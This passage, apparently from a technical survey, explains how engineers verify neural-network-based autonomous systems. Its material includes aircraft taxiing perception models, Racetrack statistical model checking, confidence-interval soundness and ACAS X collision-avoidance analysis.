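Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check that runs while the aircraft is moving. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they searched TaxiNet's last layers for patterns of activity that accompany estimates wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern combined eight conditions on individual neurons and matched 755 images, all with errors that large. When a new image matches one of the chosen patterns, the system discards the image and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

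The check rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 18%. The first three rows below come from the confusion matrices, and the others follow from putting the published rates into the chain.

| | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimated correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading estimated correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Right heading estimated as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Leaves taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
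| Turns too far within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Average moves before breaking a limit | 46 | 87 |

The check roughly halves the risk, although it improves accuracy by only a few percentage points. The aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several errors in a row, so small reductions in each error rate compound.

The predicted abort rate is less reliable. The chain gives ten rejections in a row a probability of 0.179¹⁰, about three in a hundred million, because it models each rejection as independent of the ones before. If a wet patch of tarmac caused the first rejection, the next image would probably show the same patch, so the system could abort far more often than predicted.

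### Images, states and successive frames

The analysis assumes that the test images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that these conditions do not change. At the 95% level, sampling error means the rate of 0.107 for mistaking a right heading for a left one could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.12. A change in the light can have a much larger effect, which a confidence interval calculated from images in the original light would not cover. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate confusion matrices for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. For a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead, 964 bright images produced the correct estimate and 44 produced the right position but a heading to one side. In the dark, the counts were 499 and 621.

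The paper's remedy is to build a separate model of the network for each condition. An engineer could then allow taxiing in bright light and forbid it in the dark, provided someone has identified the conditions that matter and collected images of each.

The chain also assumes that the network's errors depend only on the current band. An aircraft at the edge of the centre band looks almost the same as one just inside the next band, so the network will probably make more errors there than in the middle. The chain uses a single error rate averaged over the whole band, which is wrong for the journey if the aircraft is near the edges more often than in the test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also simplify by drawing the position and heading errors separately, although one bad image could make both estimates wrong. They point out that a matrix for pairs of position and heading would avoid this,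 and the matrices for bright and dark conditions have that form.

Errors in successive frames may be linked, as in the braking example. Suppose each wrong move in the sequence that takes the aircraft off the right side doubled the probability of the next. The sequence would then have a probability of 0.266 × 0.398 × 0.344 = 0.036, four times the original figure. The links could be weaker, since the view changes as the aircraft moves, but the confusion matrix does not show how strong they are because it records each image separately.

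A modeller can represent such links by adding recent estimates to the state, but this requires much more data. Position and heading have 15 combinations, so adding the previous estimate increases the matrix from 15 rows to 225. The 11,108 images then provide an average of about 49 per row. Adding the two previous estimates leaves about three per row.

Another approach replaces the camera with a generative model, a network that produces artificial images, and analyses the taxiing network on those images. One test problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) joins an image generator to a taxiing controller. The combined network has only four inputs: position, heading and two numbers that stand for all other variation in the image. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses a learned model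 of the surroundings to verify a taxiing network. This approach avoids sorting the network's errors into a few bands, but the result depends on whether the generator can produce the shadows, markings and weather that a real camera would record.

### Intervals with a margin for each band

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single rates with ranges to address both the limited data and the variation within a band. This makes the whole system an interval MDP. The test case is a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, with the distance divided into bins.

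Suppose there are 20 bins and the engineer wants 95% confidence in the whole model. Each bin then needs an interval at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/20 = 99.75%, so that the chance of at least one interval being wrong is no more than 5%. If the network detects the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 images from one bin, the interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.93. This interval covers only the average detection probability in the bin, so the method also fits a smooth curve of detection probability against distance and measures how much the curve changes across the bin. If it changes by 0.05, the method widens the interval by 0.05 at each end, to 0.82 to 0.98.

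Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds contain the system's true probability of safety at the chosen confidence level. The theorem assumes that the margin taken from the curve is at least as large as the true variation within each bin. They say this largely held in their tests but leave studying it theoretically to future work.

They first tried the method on simulated detections, where the probability of detection at each distance was known. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The computed range contained the observed safety probability for every bin width they tried, though wide bins produced very loose bounds. Without the extra margin, the range contained that probability only when the bins were very narrow.

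A further experiment used the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The data were 181,000 images and detection results from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. In 500 separate braking trials from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70 at the 95% level. The method's bounds were correct for every bin width, whereas an earlier method that used measured rates without intervals was wrong every time.

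These trials are good evidence that the extra margin matters, but weaker evidence for the confidence level. The 181,000 images came from 500 approaches to the same car, about 360 per approach, and neighbouring images look much alike. The formula for the intervals treats every image as independent, so it overstates how much information the data contain. The method also represents the detector by its detection probability at each distance, so it doesn't account for whether the detector missed the obstacle in the previous frame.

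### Assuming that closer is more dangerous

These models can become very large. A state might cover all distances from 20 to 21 metres and a small range of speeds, so after one time step the car could be in any of several neighbouring states. A cautious modeller includes each as an open choice, and the model checker has to consider all the combinations.

*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of choices by assuming which states are safer. A car that is farther from an obstacle is usually less likely to hit it, so the modeller can delete transitions to the safer states and keep those to the more dangerous ones. If the assumption holds everywhere, the smaller model provably never overstates the system's safety.

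The assumption can fail because a detector works better at short range, so a car that is slightly closer to the obstacle may see it sooner and be safer. The braking model includes this effect and lets the chance of a detection depend on the detector's recent results, which accounts for some of the dependence between frames. The experiments also covered water tanks, which must neither overflow nor run dry, so a middling level is safest. In both systems, the smaller models made probabilistic model checking about ten times faster. The assumption held in most states but not all, and the estimates still did not overstate safety in the experiments. When the assumption does not hold in every state, however, the proof no longer applies, and only the experiments support the estimates.

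### Checking a bound in new conditions

Suppose an engineer has proved a bound with images from one airport and wants to use the system at another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose collecting images at the new airport and computing the probability that the old model still applies.

The method starts with an interval MDP built from the original data and uses a model checker to find the lowest probability of success it allows. It then uses Bayesian statistics, which represents beliefs about an unknown rate as a probability distribution and updates them with data. Suppose the original model allows the camera to miss between 8% and 12% of obstacles in some state, and all miss rates seem equally likely before the new test. If the camera misses 20 of 200 obstacles in the new place, the probability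 that the true rate lies in the old range is about 65%. With 30 misses, it is below 10%. The final guarantee has two levels, such as a 65% probability that the model applies and, if it does, at least a 90% probability that the vehicle succeeds.

One of the systems Peper and colleagues tested was a simulated vehicle that had to reach a waypoint without hitting two barriers. They divided the area into 576 squares and collected 200 position estimates in each. In unchanged conditions the vehicle succeeded in every run, while the model guaranteed a success probability of only 0.58. They then shifted the position estimates by a fixed amount. The method gave the old model a score between 0.65 and 0.78 on four unshifted test sets, and a score of zero on ten sets with shifts large enough to cut the success rate to between 51% and 3%. They left out smaller shifts because they could not say conclusively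 whether the old model still applied. The method therefore detected severe changes, but the test provides little evidence about the modest ones that an engineer might overlook.

The proof also requires the rates in every square to fit the old model, but the score is only the median over all the squares. Half of them may fit worse than the score suggests, and the vehicle might spend most of its time in those. If each of the 576 squares independently had a 70% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them did would be practically zero. Using the worst square would be more cautious, but the researchers found it too sensitive to squares with little data.

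The other test was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car must build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The model guaranteed success with probability 0.9991 from two starting points, but in both the car was already close to the top and moving at or near its highest speed. According to the paper, the method produces large models and needs a lot of data for each state.

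### Designing a controller around the errors

So far, engineers have used models to check a controller that someone else designed. The same models can also help to choose a controller, which is called synthesis. The engineer leaves the controller's decisions open, and an algorithm searches for a policy that meets the requirements. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear trend towards synthesis in robotics.

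Perception errors make synthesis harder because the controller has to act on the network's estimates rather than the true state. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) presents a controller designed to keep drivers attentive when they share control with an automated system. Its model covers several kinds of alert and several speed levels. The 2021 design did not yet include the network that predicts how drivers will take over. The DeepDECS method, which Calinescu and his co-authors described in full in 2024, accounts for the errors of such networks during synthesis. According to *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), the method uses probabilistic model checking to find a controller that satisfies the requirements.

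Suppose a network mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one in 20% of checks, and the car sounds an alert whenever the network's estimate is "distracted". The probability that a distracted driver gets no alert must be at most 0.01. If the errors are independent, this probability is 0.2 after one check, 0.04 after two and 0.008 after three, so the algorithm would choose three checks. If the network were treated as perfect, one check would seem to be enough. The algorithm might choose fewer than three if the controller could also slow the car, or more if each check also had a high chance of bothering an attentive driver.

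Synthesis also makes errors in the measured rates more harmful. The algorithm compares many controllers and picks one that looks safe, so it tends to favour those that benefit from a measured rate being too low. Intervals would reduce this problem, but Păsăreanu and colleagues note that DeepDECS does not compute them. The 2025 paper on robot collision avoidance deals with changing conditions instead. Its method updates the neural network, measures the network's errors again and uses them to synthesise a new controller while the robot is operating.

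### Combining several models

It is often awkward to describe a whole machine with a single Markov chain. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework that analyses several models together, even when they are of different types. One example is a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat.

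The robot needs four models. A continuous-time Markov chain describes how the arm picks up the coat, since the task has a 90-second limit. A discrete-time Markov chain describes a camera system that judges whether the person is comfortable, using a fast classifier, a slower but more accurate one, or both. Another Markov chain determines how often to use each classifier. The fourth model covers the dressing itself, in which the robot must choose whether to dress the person slowly or quickly without knowing for certain how the person feels.

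Results from one model become transition probabilities in another. Suppose the arm makes two attempts a minute on average, succeeds in 80% of them and gives up after half of its failures. It then picks up the coat within 90 seconds with probability

(0.8 / 0.9) · (1 − e^(−2.7)) ≈ 0.83,

and the dressing model uses 0.83 as the probability that dressing can begin. Some models depend on each other in a circle. The accuracy of the camera system determines how often the robot uses each classifier, and that choice in turn affects the accuracy. ULTIMATE works out these dependencies and finds values that are consistent with all the models.

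It also estimates the numbers that must come from outside, such as the arm's success rate. If the arm succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, the usual estimate is 0.8. An engineer with relevant experience can use Bayesian inference to combine that experience with the trials. If the experience is equivalent to 100 earlier attempts with 90 successes, the combined estimate is 98/110, or about 0.89. This is better than 0.8 if the earlier attempts were similar, but worse if they took place in a tidy laboratory and the robot will work in a cluttered bedroom.

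Passing single probabilities between models can also hide a shared cause of failure. Calinescu and colleagues note that the arm's performance depends on the lighting, which would affect a camera too. Suppose that the arm and the camera system each succeed with probability 0.95 in well-lit homes and 0.65 in dark ones. If half of all homes are dark, each has an average success rate of 0.8, and multiplying the averages gives 0.64 for both succeeding. That is close to the true average of 0.66, but it hides the difference between homes, since both succeed with probability 0.90 in a well-lit home and only 0.42 in a dark one.

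## A neural network that drives on a racetrack

TaxiNet estimated where the aircraft was, and a fixed table turned those estimates into steering, but other networks choose actions directly. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to measure how well such a network acts and tried it on Racetrack, a small driving game. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in more detail and applies it to larger tracks.

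### The game and its driver

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. The track is a grid with a start line, a goal line and walls. The car has a position and a velocity, each a pair of whole numbers. At every step the driver picks one of nine accelerations, each changing both parts of the velocity by −1, 0 or 1, and the car moves by its new velocity. It crashes if its path crosses a wall or leaves the grid.

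The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the acceleration has no effect and the car keeps its old velocity. Suppose the car is at (10, 5) with velocity (2, 0), and the driver chooses the acceleration (−1, 1). With probability 0.8 the velocity becomes (1, 1) and the car moves to (11, 6). Otherwise it slides on to (12, 5), where there may be a wall. The driver's choices and the random slips together form a Markov decision process.

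The game leaves out most of what makes driving hard. It has no other traffic, and the weather never changes. The network also receives the car's exact position and velocity, so there are no perception errors of the kind that mattered for the aircraft.

The network takes 15 numbers as input: the position, the velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the way to the goal. It has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output for each acceleration, which makes about 5,800 adjustable weights. Gros and colleagues used deep Q-learning to train networks for each of three maps. In this method, a network learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and the car takes the action with the highest prediction. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, and a crash subtracted between 20 and 50. Each step before a reward reduced its value by 1%, which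 encouraged short routes.

They chose these numbers because training worked well with them. With a larger penalty for crashing, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with a smaller one, they learned to crash quickly. The reward is therefore a poor substitute for a safety requirement. With a crash penalty of 50, a 20-step route that ends in a crash 10% of the time earns about 69.5 points on average, while a 40-step route that never crashes earns 66.9, so a network that maximized its average reward would take the riskier route.

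### The network as a policy

A network that maps each state to an action can serve as a policy for this MDP. At each decision, the simulator passes the car's state to the network and carries out the action it returns. Only the slips remain random, so the result is a Markov chain.

The simulator does not inspect the network's weights, so it would treat a much larger network or a hand-coded controller the same way. If a network returns an action that the model does not allow, the chain moves to a "stalled" state. Gros and colleagues could have had the simulator substitute the network's next-best action, but they wanted such mistakes to show up in the results.

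They built this into modes, the statistical model checker of the Modest Toolset. For each cell of the track, modes starts the car there at a standstill and simulates many runs of up to 10,000 steps. It then estimates the probability of reaching the goal without a crash, with a target error of 0.01 at the 95% confidence level. Colouring each cell by its estimate produces a heat map of the track.

To test how the method scales, they divided every cell of one track into smaller squares. With 25 squares per cell, the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs for each starting square hardly increased, but the runs became longer, so the time for each square grew roughly in line with the size of the map. Because every square was tested, the whole scaling study still used 158,377 hours of processing time.

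In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) also applied statistical model checking to learned controllers and concluded that it can provide high assurance for them.

### What the heat maps revealed

On the smallest map, Barto-small, the crash probability was below 0.1 from most starting cells. It generally rose with distance from the goal, but was also relatively high in the left turn just before the goal. The Ring map was clearly more dangerous. Gros and colleagues report crash probabilities above 0.5 over significant parts of it. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning for System Verification* (Klauck, 2022) puts them above 0.25.

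The two accounts differ more on the third map, Barto-big. The journal article describes it as no safer than Ring, whereas Klauck, who ran the experiments, calls it relatively safe, with crash probabilities mostly below 0.1. But Klauck adds that from many cells in the first half of the track, the car neither crashed nor reached the goal. A car that circles forever has a crash probability of zero, so the probability of reaching the goal is a better measure of this network.

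The heat maps also revealed faults that were not visible in the training records. On Barto-big, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, so an engineer who looked only at the reward would have kept the later network. That network was more likely to reach the goal over the map as a whole, but in one area near the start its chance of doing so had dropped below 0.25.

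On Ring, Gros and colleagues compared a network that always began its training runs on the start line with one that began them anywhere on the track. The first network took about 17,000 runs to reach the goal for the first time. It happened to take the lower route, and after that it hardly explored the upper one. It performed very badly from the upper part of the track, which matters if something pushes the car off the lower route.

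They also tested a network on a more slippery road, where accelerations failed 50% of the time instead of 20%. Even the best controller would sometimes fail on such a road, so they removed the network from the Barto-big model and used mcsta, the exact model checker of the Modest Toolset, to compute the best achievable probability of reaching the goal from each cell. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line. Klauck points out a small area near the start where the extra slipping helped, because it pushed the car out of a region where the network had learned to stop or drive in circles.

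The network may fall short of the optimum because it learned poorly, but also because it trained on a road with 20% slips, while the optimal policy was designed for 50%. The network has no input for how slippery the road is. Computing the optimum at 20% would separate the two causes. The comparison is limited to maps small enough for exact checking. Hartmanns and Klauck's *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies* extends the Racetrack experiments to a third approach, which samples many simple policies and keeps the best.

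### Using the estimates during training

An engineer who knows where a network is weak can train it more in those places. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) explain that training maximises the average reward, so it may barely improve the network's behaviour in rare but critical situations. They therefore add an evaluation stage at regular intervals, in which statistical model checking tests the current network from different regions of the track. The next stage of training gives priority to the regions where the network did badly. The tests can use any objective, such as the crash probability, even if training itself needs a different reward to work.

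The project's website, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, reports that evaluation stages can significantly improve performance both in critical situations and on the chosen objective, but gives no figures. The same group later built MoGym, a toolbox that *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes as a single framework for training and verification. MoGym trains the network on the same formal model that is later used to check it. This avoids a mismatch between two simulators, but a mistake in the model affects both the training and the check.

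Final estimates should come from fresh runs of the chosen version. As in controller synthesis, picking the saved version of the network with the best estimate favours versions whose estimates are too high by chance, and fresh runs remove this bias.

### How many runs are enough

The formula that tells an engineer when to stop simulating, n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), comes from a bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. Let p be the true probability of reaching the goal, let Xᵢ be 1 if run i reaches it and 0 otherwise, and let p̂ be the share of the n runs that do. For any t > 0, a standard inequality gives

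P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tnε) · E[e^(t·Σ(Xᵢ − p))].

The runs are independent, so the expectation splits into n equal factors. Each factor is at most e^(t²/8), by a result of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(−tnε + nt²/8), which is smallest at t = 4ε and then equals e^(−2nε²). The same bound applies to estimates that are too low. The probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is thus at most 2e^(−2nε²), and this has to be no larger than δ:

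2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at the 95% level, this gives the 18,445 runs mentioned earlier. The derivation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of states. It requires only that the runs are independent, have the same success probability and end in a clear yes or no.

The bound applies to one policy in one simulator. Retraining produces a new policy, and changing the slip probability produces a new Markov chain, so either change requires new runs. In the heat maps, the car starts at a standstill, so a good value for a cell is little evidence of how a car would perform if it entered that cell at high speed. No number of runs provides evidence that a real road behaves like the grid.

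The formula also requires more runs than necessary. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible number of successes. The interval contains every value of p for which the observed count would not be too unlikely. For the same error and confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs.

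That is the worst case, when p is close to 0.5 and the results vary most. A common approximation puts the number of runs at 3.84 · p(1 − p)/ε², which gives 9,604 when p is 0.5 but only 380 when p is 0.99. In the Racetrack experiments, barely trained networks nearly always crashed and well-trained ones nearly always reached the goal, so both were quick to test, while half-trained networks took longest. Klauck's maps of the number of runs per cell use bands from fewer than 512 to more than 16,000.

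### Rare crashes

For rare crashes, as with the brake, the error has to be small in proportion to the crash probability, which is now p. If r is the relative error, the approximation becomes

n ≈ 3.84 · (1 − p) / (r² · p).

Estimating a crash probability of 0.001 to within 10% of its value takes about 384,000 runs. Estimating a probability of one in a million to the same relative precision takes 384 million. Each call to the Racetrack network took between 1 and 4 milliseconds. At 2 milliseconds per call, a 20-step run lasts 0.04 seconds, and 384 million runs would take one processor about six months. An engineer who only needs to show that the probability is below some limit can use fewer runs if none of them ends in a crash.

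Some techniques get more information from each run. Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *STMC*, spread the random numbers more evenly than pure chance would. They divide the numbers' range into slices, draw from every slice, and pair draws with their opposites. With many slices, this reduced the number of runs more than threefold on average, which would shorten six months of runs to less than two.

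Rare-event simulation can save far more. In multilevel splitting, the engineer defines a series of levels that lead towards a crash. The simulator records the states in which runs reach the first level, starts many new runs from those states, records which of them reach the second, and so on. The estimate is the product of the success rates at each level:

p = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ.

Consider a crash with a probability of one in a million that a run can reach only by passing through six levels, each reached from the one before with a probability of 0.1. Estimating the crash probability with a relative error of 10% then takes about 21,000 runs per level, or roughly 125,000 partial runs in total, instead of 384 million full ones.

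That calculation assumes ideal levels, where every state recorded at a level is about equally likely to lead to a crash. The engineer chooses the levels, and a bad choice can make the estimate much too low. For Racetrack, distance to the nearest wall would be a poor measure of danger, because a fast car five cells away may be unable to avoid a crash while a slow car beside the wall is safe. Most runs that reached the inner levels would be slow and harmless, and the few fast runs likely to crash might not appear among them. The simulator must also be able to save a state and restart from it, which is easy on a grid but may be difficult with a complex vehicle simulator.

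*Statistical Verification of Neural Networks* adapts multilevel splitting to estimate how often a network, tested on its own, violates a required property. The method handles larger networks than classical formal verification can. For a driving policy, the simulation would have to follow whole journeys, because a crash may result from several ordinary-looking decisions in a row.

### Intervals that miss too often

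The most familiar confidence interval, often called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The normal-approximation interval assumes that p̂ follows a bell curve around p, which is a poor approximation when p is near 0 or 1. Suppose that a car crashes with probability 0.001 and an engineer simulates 1,000 runs. The probability that no run crashes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. In that case p̂ is 0 and the interval has zero width, so the engineer would report with "95% confidence" that the car never crashes. For the same 1,000 runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends from 0 to about 0.0037, which includes the true value. Across repeated experiments, the normal-approximation interval contains the true value only about 63% of the time.

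Another problem is that many tools recalculate the interval after each run and stop once it is narrow enough. The interval is narrowest when p̂ is near 0 or 1, so a tool is more likely to stop just when chance has pushed the estimate towards an extreme. Even Clopper-Pearson intervals lose their guarantee when used this way. Calculating the number of runs in advance avoids the problem, as does a two-step method that allots part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate and uses that estimate to set the final number of runs.

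Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever the true value is. They surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers. When the user fixed the number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities. When the user fixed the error and the tool chose the number of runs, only two of ten used one, and both relied on the formula that gives 18,445 runs.

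The survey also affects how to read the Racetrack results. modes did not use that formula for them, because it would have required the same number of runs for every cell, and the numbers varied widely. Before the 2024 repair, when the user set the allowed error, modes defaulted to an adaptive method by Chen, which appears to reach the stated confidence in tests but has no complete proof. If the experiments used this method, their estimates are probably as accurate as claimed, but the 95% confidence level has not been proven.

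The repaired version of modes gives priority to sound methods. According to the paper's text, it uses the Clopper-Pearson interval to calculate the number of runs in advance, but the paper's list of defaults has the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which can fall slightly short of its stated confidence. An engineer who needs a guarantee should select the method explicitly.

Averages, such as the mean cost of a journey, are harder to estimate than probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, an outcome with a probability of about one in 1,000 accounts for almost the whole average. A sample of 500 runs misses this outcome about 61% of the time, and the usual 95% confidence interval then lies far below the true average. The interval therefore contained the true average only 39% of the time. If the cost of a run has a known maximum, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz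 inequality. It bounds the whole distribution of costs at once, and its interval for the average is never wider than the one from Hoeffding's inequality and can be half as wide.

Often there is no such maximum, since a car may circle for any length of time before it reaches the goal. modes now gives only a lower bound in these cases. With 18,445 runs at the 95% level, it replaces the largest 1% of the observed costs with zero and takes the average. This bound can prove that a system's cost is too high, but it can't prove that the cost is low enough, which is what a safety requirement usually needs. Budde and colleagues prove that two-sided bounds are possible in theory, but for one chain with five states their construction has to allow for runs of more than 500 million steps.

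### One sample for many specifications

A heat map contains hundreds of estimates, and the 95% confidence level applies to each separately. Barto-big is a grid of 30 × 33 = 990 cells, so if each estimate had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 would be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the engineer can divide the permitted 5% by 990, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for their distance bins. Each cell then needs 52,933 runs, almost three times as many as before.

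This doesn't help an engineer who chooses the specification after seeing the data. The engineer might watch 300 runs, notice that the car never came within two cells of a wall, and adopt that as a requirement. Ordinary confidence intervals assume the requirement was fixed beforehand. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) gives guarantees that cover a class of specifications at once, so the engineer can choose any of them after seeing the data.

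The distance example shows why this is possible. If 300 runs are independent, the probability that none is among the 1% of all runs in which the car comes closest to a wall is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. With 95% confidence, then, the sample includes at least one such run, so in at least 99% of future runs the car will stay at least as far from the walls as it did in the closest sampled run. This holds even though the distance limit came from the data, because the argument covers every possible distance.

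Blohm extends the argument using ε-nets. For a given class of specifications, a sample of runs is an ε-net if it contains a violation of every specification that the system violates with probability ε or more. Any specification that every run in an ε-net satisfies therefore has a violation probability below ε. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the system. It grows roughly in proportion to the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures the richness of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of runs that the specifications can divide into accepted and rejected runs in every possible way. Minimum-distance requirements have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can accept a run that came close to the wall and reject one that stayed further away. Adding a speed limit to each requirement raises the dimension to 2.

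Blohm applies the method to the robustness of neural networks against small changes in their inputs, and to requirements written in signal temporal logic, a language for properties of signals over time. One such requirement is that the speed must fall below a certain value within a certain number of seconds after an alarm. For signals that do not vary too wildly, Blohm bounds the VC dimension of any such requirement template, and reports that the number of samples required was manageable even for complex classes.

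The guarantee covers only specifications that every sampled run satisfies. If a Racetrack network crashes in 10% of runs, the requirement "never crashes" would fail almost immediately, and the engineer would have to estimate the crash probability as usual. The guarantee also requires future runs to follow the same distribution as the sample, so 300 clean runs on a road with a 20% chance of slipping would not support any guarantee for a road with a 50% chance.

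## Aircraft collision avoidance, from table to neural network

Simulation was enough to find the weak spots of a network in a driving game, but an aircraft collision avoidance system should fail so rarely that researchers have tried to prove it safe. Much of this work concerns ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing to replace TCAS, the system that large commercial aircraft carry. TCAS uses fixed rules to advise the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

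ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table that its designers computed from a Markov decision process (MDP) that models aircraft encounters. For ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, researchers also tried compressing the table into neural networks.

### How the table works

In the MDP, an encounter begins 40 seconds before the two aircraft would be at the same horizontal position. The encounter counts as a near mid-air collision if their heights differ by less than 100 feet when they reach that position. A state records the height difference, the two climb rates, the latest advisory and whether the pilot is following it. Each second, ACAS X chooses an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "clear of conflict", and chance determines how the aircraft move. A pilot who receives a new climb or descend advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second, so the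 average response time is about six seconds.

The designers allowed 21 values for the height difference and for each climb rate, which gives about 4.8 million states over the 40 seconds. They assigned a large cost to a near collision and smaller costs to alerts, to stronger advisories and to reversals from climbing to descending. The expected cost of giving advisory a in state s with k seconds left is

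T_k(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, t) · min over a′ of T_{k−1}(t, a′), summed over next states t,

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost and a′ is the next advisory. The calculation starts at k = 0, where only near collisions have a cost, and works backwards. The table stores the results, and in flight ACAS X interpolates between grid points and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. Since alerts also have a cost, the best table by this measure is not the one with the fewest collisions.

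### Late pilots and coarse grids

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied probabilistic model checking to a published earlier version of the table. PRISM loaded a simplified version of the model but could not analyse it, so they wrote their own program. It needs only the values for k − 1 seconds to compute those for k, which reduces memory use to a fortieth.

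The highest probability of a near collision from any starting state was 0.000692. If the pilot always responds at once, it falls to 0.000000023, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the risk in the model therefore comes from pilots who respond late or not at all, and the result depends heavily on the assumed 1/6 chance of responding each second. Under that assumption, 2.6% of pilots have still not responded to an advisory after 20 seconds. Only studies of real pilots could confirm this.

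The remaining collisions required unusual behaviour from the other aircraft, which the literature calls the intruder. In one, the aircraft were on course to pass safely, but the intruder began to climb. ACAS X advised its own pilot to descend. At that moment the intruder's climb rate began to fall, and the aircraft ended up 100 feet apart.

The table also appeared to have a dangerous gap. When the aircraft were at nearly the same height with less than about 12 seconds left, ACAS X gave no advisory. To find out how often this could matter, von Essen and Giannakopoulou checked the formula

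P=? [ F ( P=1 [ X COC ] ∧ P>0.1 [ F NMAC ] ) ]

Here X means "in the next state", COC is "clear of conflict" and NMAC is a near mid-air collision. The formula represents the probability of ever reaching a state in which ACAS X is certain to give no advisory even though the risk of an NMAC exceeds 10%. This probability was 0.3% from the worst starting state, so encounters can reach such a state but rarely do.

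These probabilities also depend on the grid. For a set of encounters on a likely collision course, the average probability of a near collision was 0.000485 with 41 values for each quantity, and 0.000290 with a finer grid of up to 201 values. The researchers also simulated 38.8 million encounters without a grid, which put the probability between 0.000248 and 0.000258 at 95% confidence. The coarser calculation was exact for its own model but gave nearly twice the simulated figure. Both grids overestimated the risk, which is the safer error, but the researchers note that this is not guaranteed.

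With the original costs, tables computed on finer grids allowed more collisions, because the extra precision went toward reducing alerts. When the researchers also searched for new costs, they found tables with about 17% fewer near collisions than the original and no more alerts, at least when they evaluated both on the new table's grid.

### Safe regions under continuous motion

A proof about aircraft that move continuously avoids the grid. In 2015, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, worked out the regions where an intruder must be for a given advisory to be safe, and checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera. It then compared these regions with the table. The regions do not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them when the table changes.

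Suppose that two aircraft fly towards each other at the same height and the pilot of one receives the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second. The slowest permitted climb after t seconds has reached the height

h(t) = 4.02t² for the first 3.1 seconds, and 25t − 39 afterwards.

A near collision now means that the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If r is the distance between them, v their closing speed and the intruder stays level, the advisory is safe when, at every time t,

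|r − v·t| > 500 or h(t) > 100.

The climbing aircraft passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, the advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 6,050 feet away. Any faster climb is also safe, so the proof covers infinitely many paths without assigning probabilities to them.

A second version of the theorem allows the pilot five seconds to respond. During that time, the aircraft may accelerate upward or downward at up to 0.5 g. The worst case is a steep dive, which raises the safe distance in the example to about 45,000 feet. Few pilots would dive for five seconds after an order to climb, so this guarantee is very cautious.

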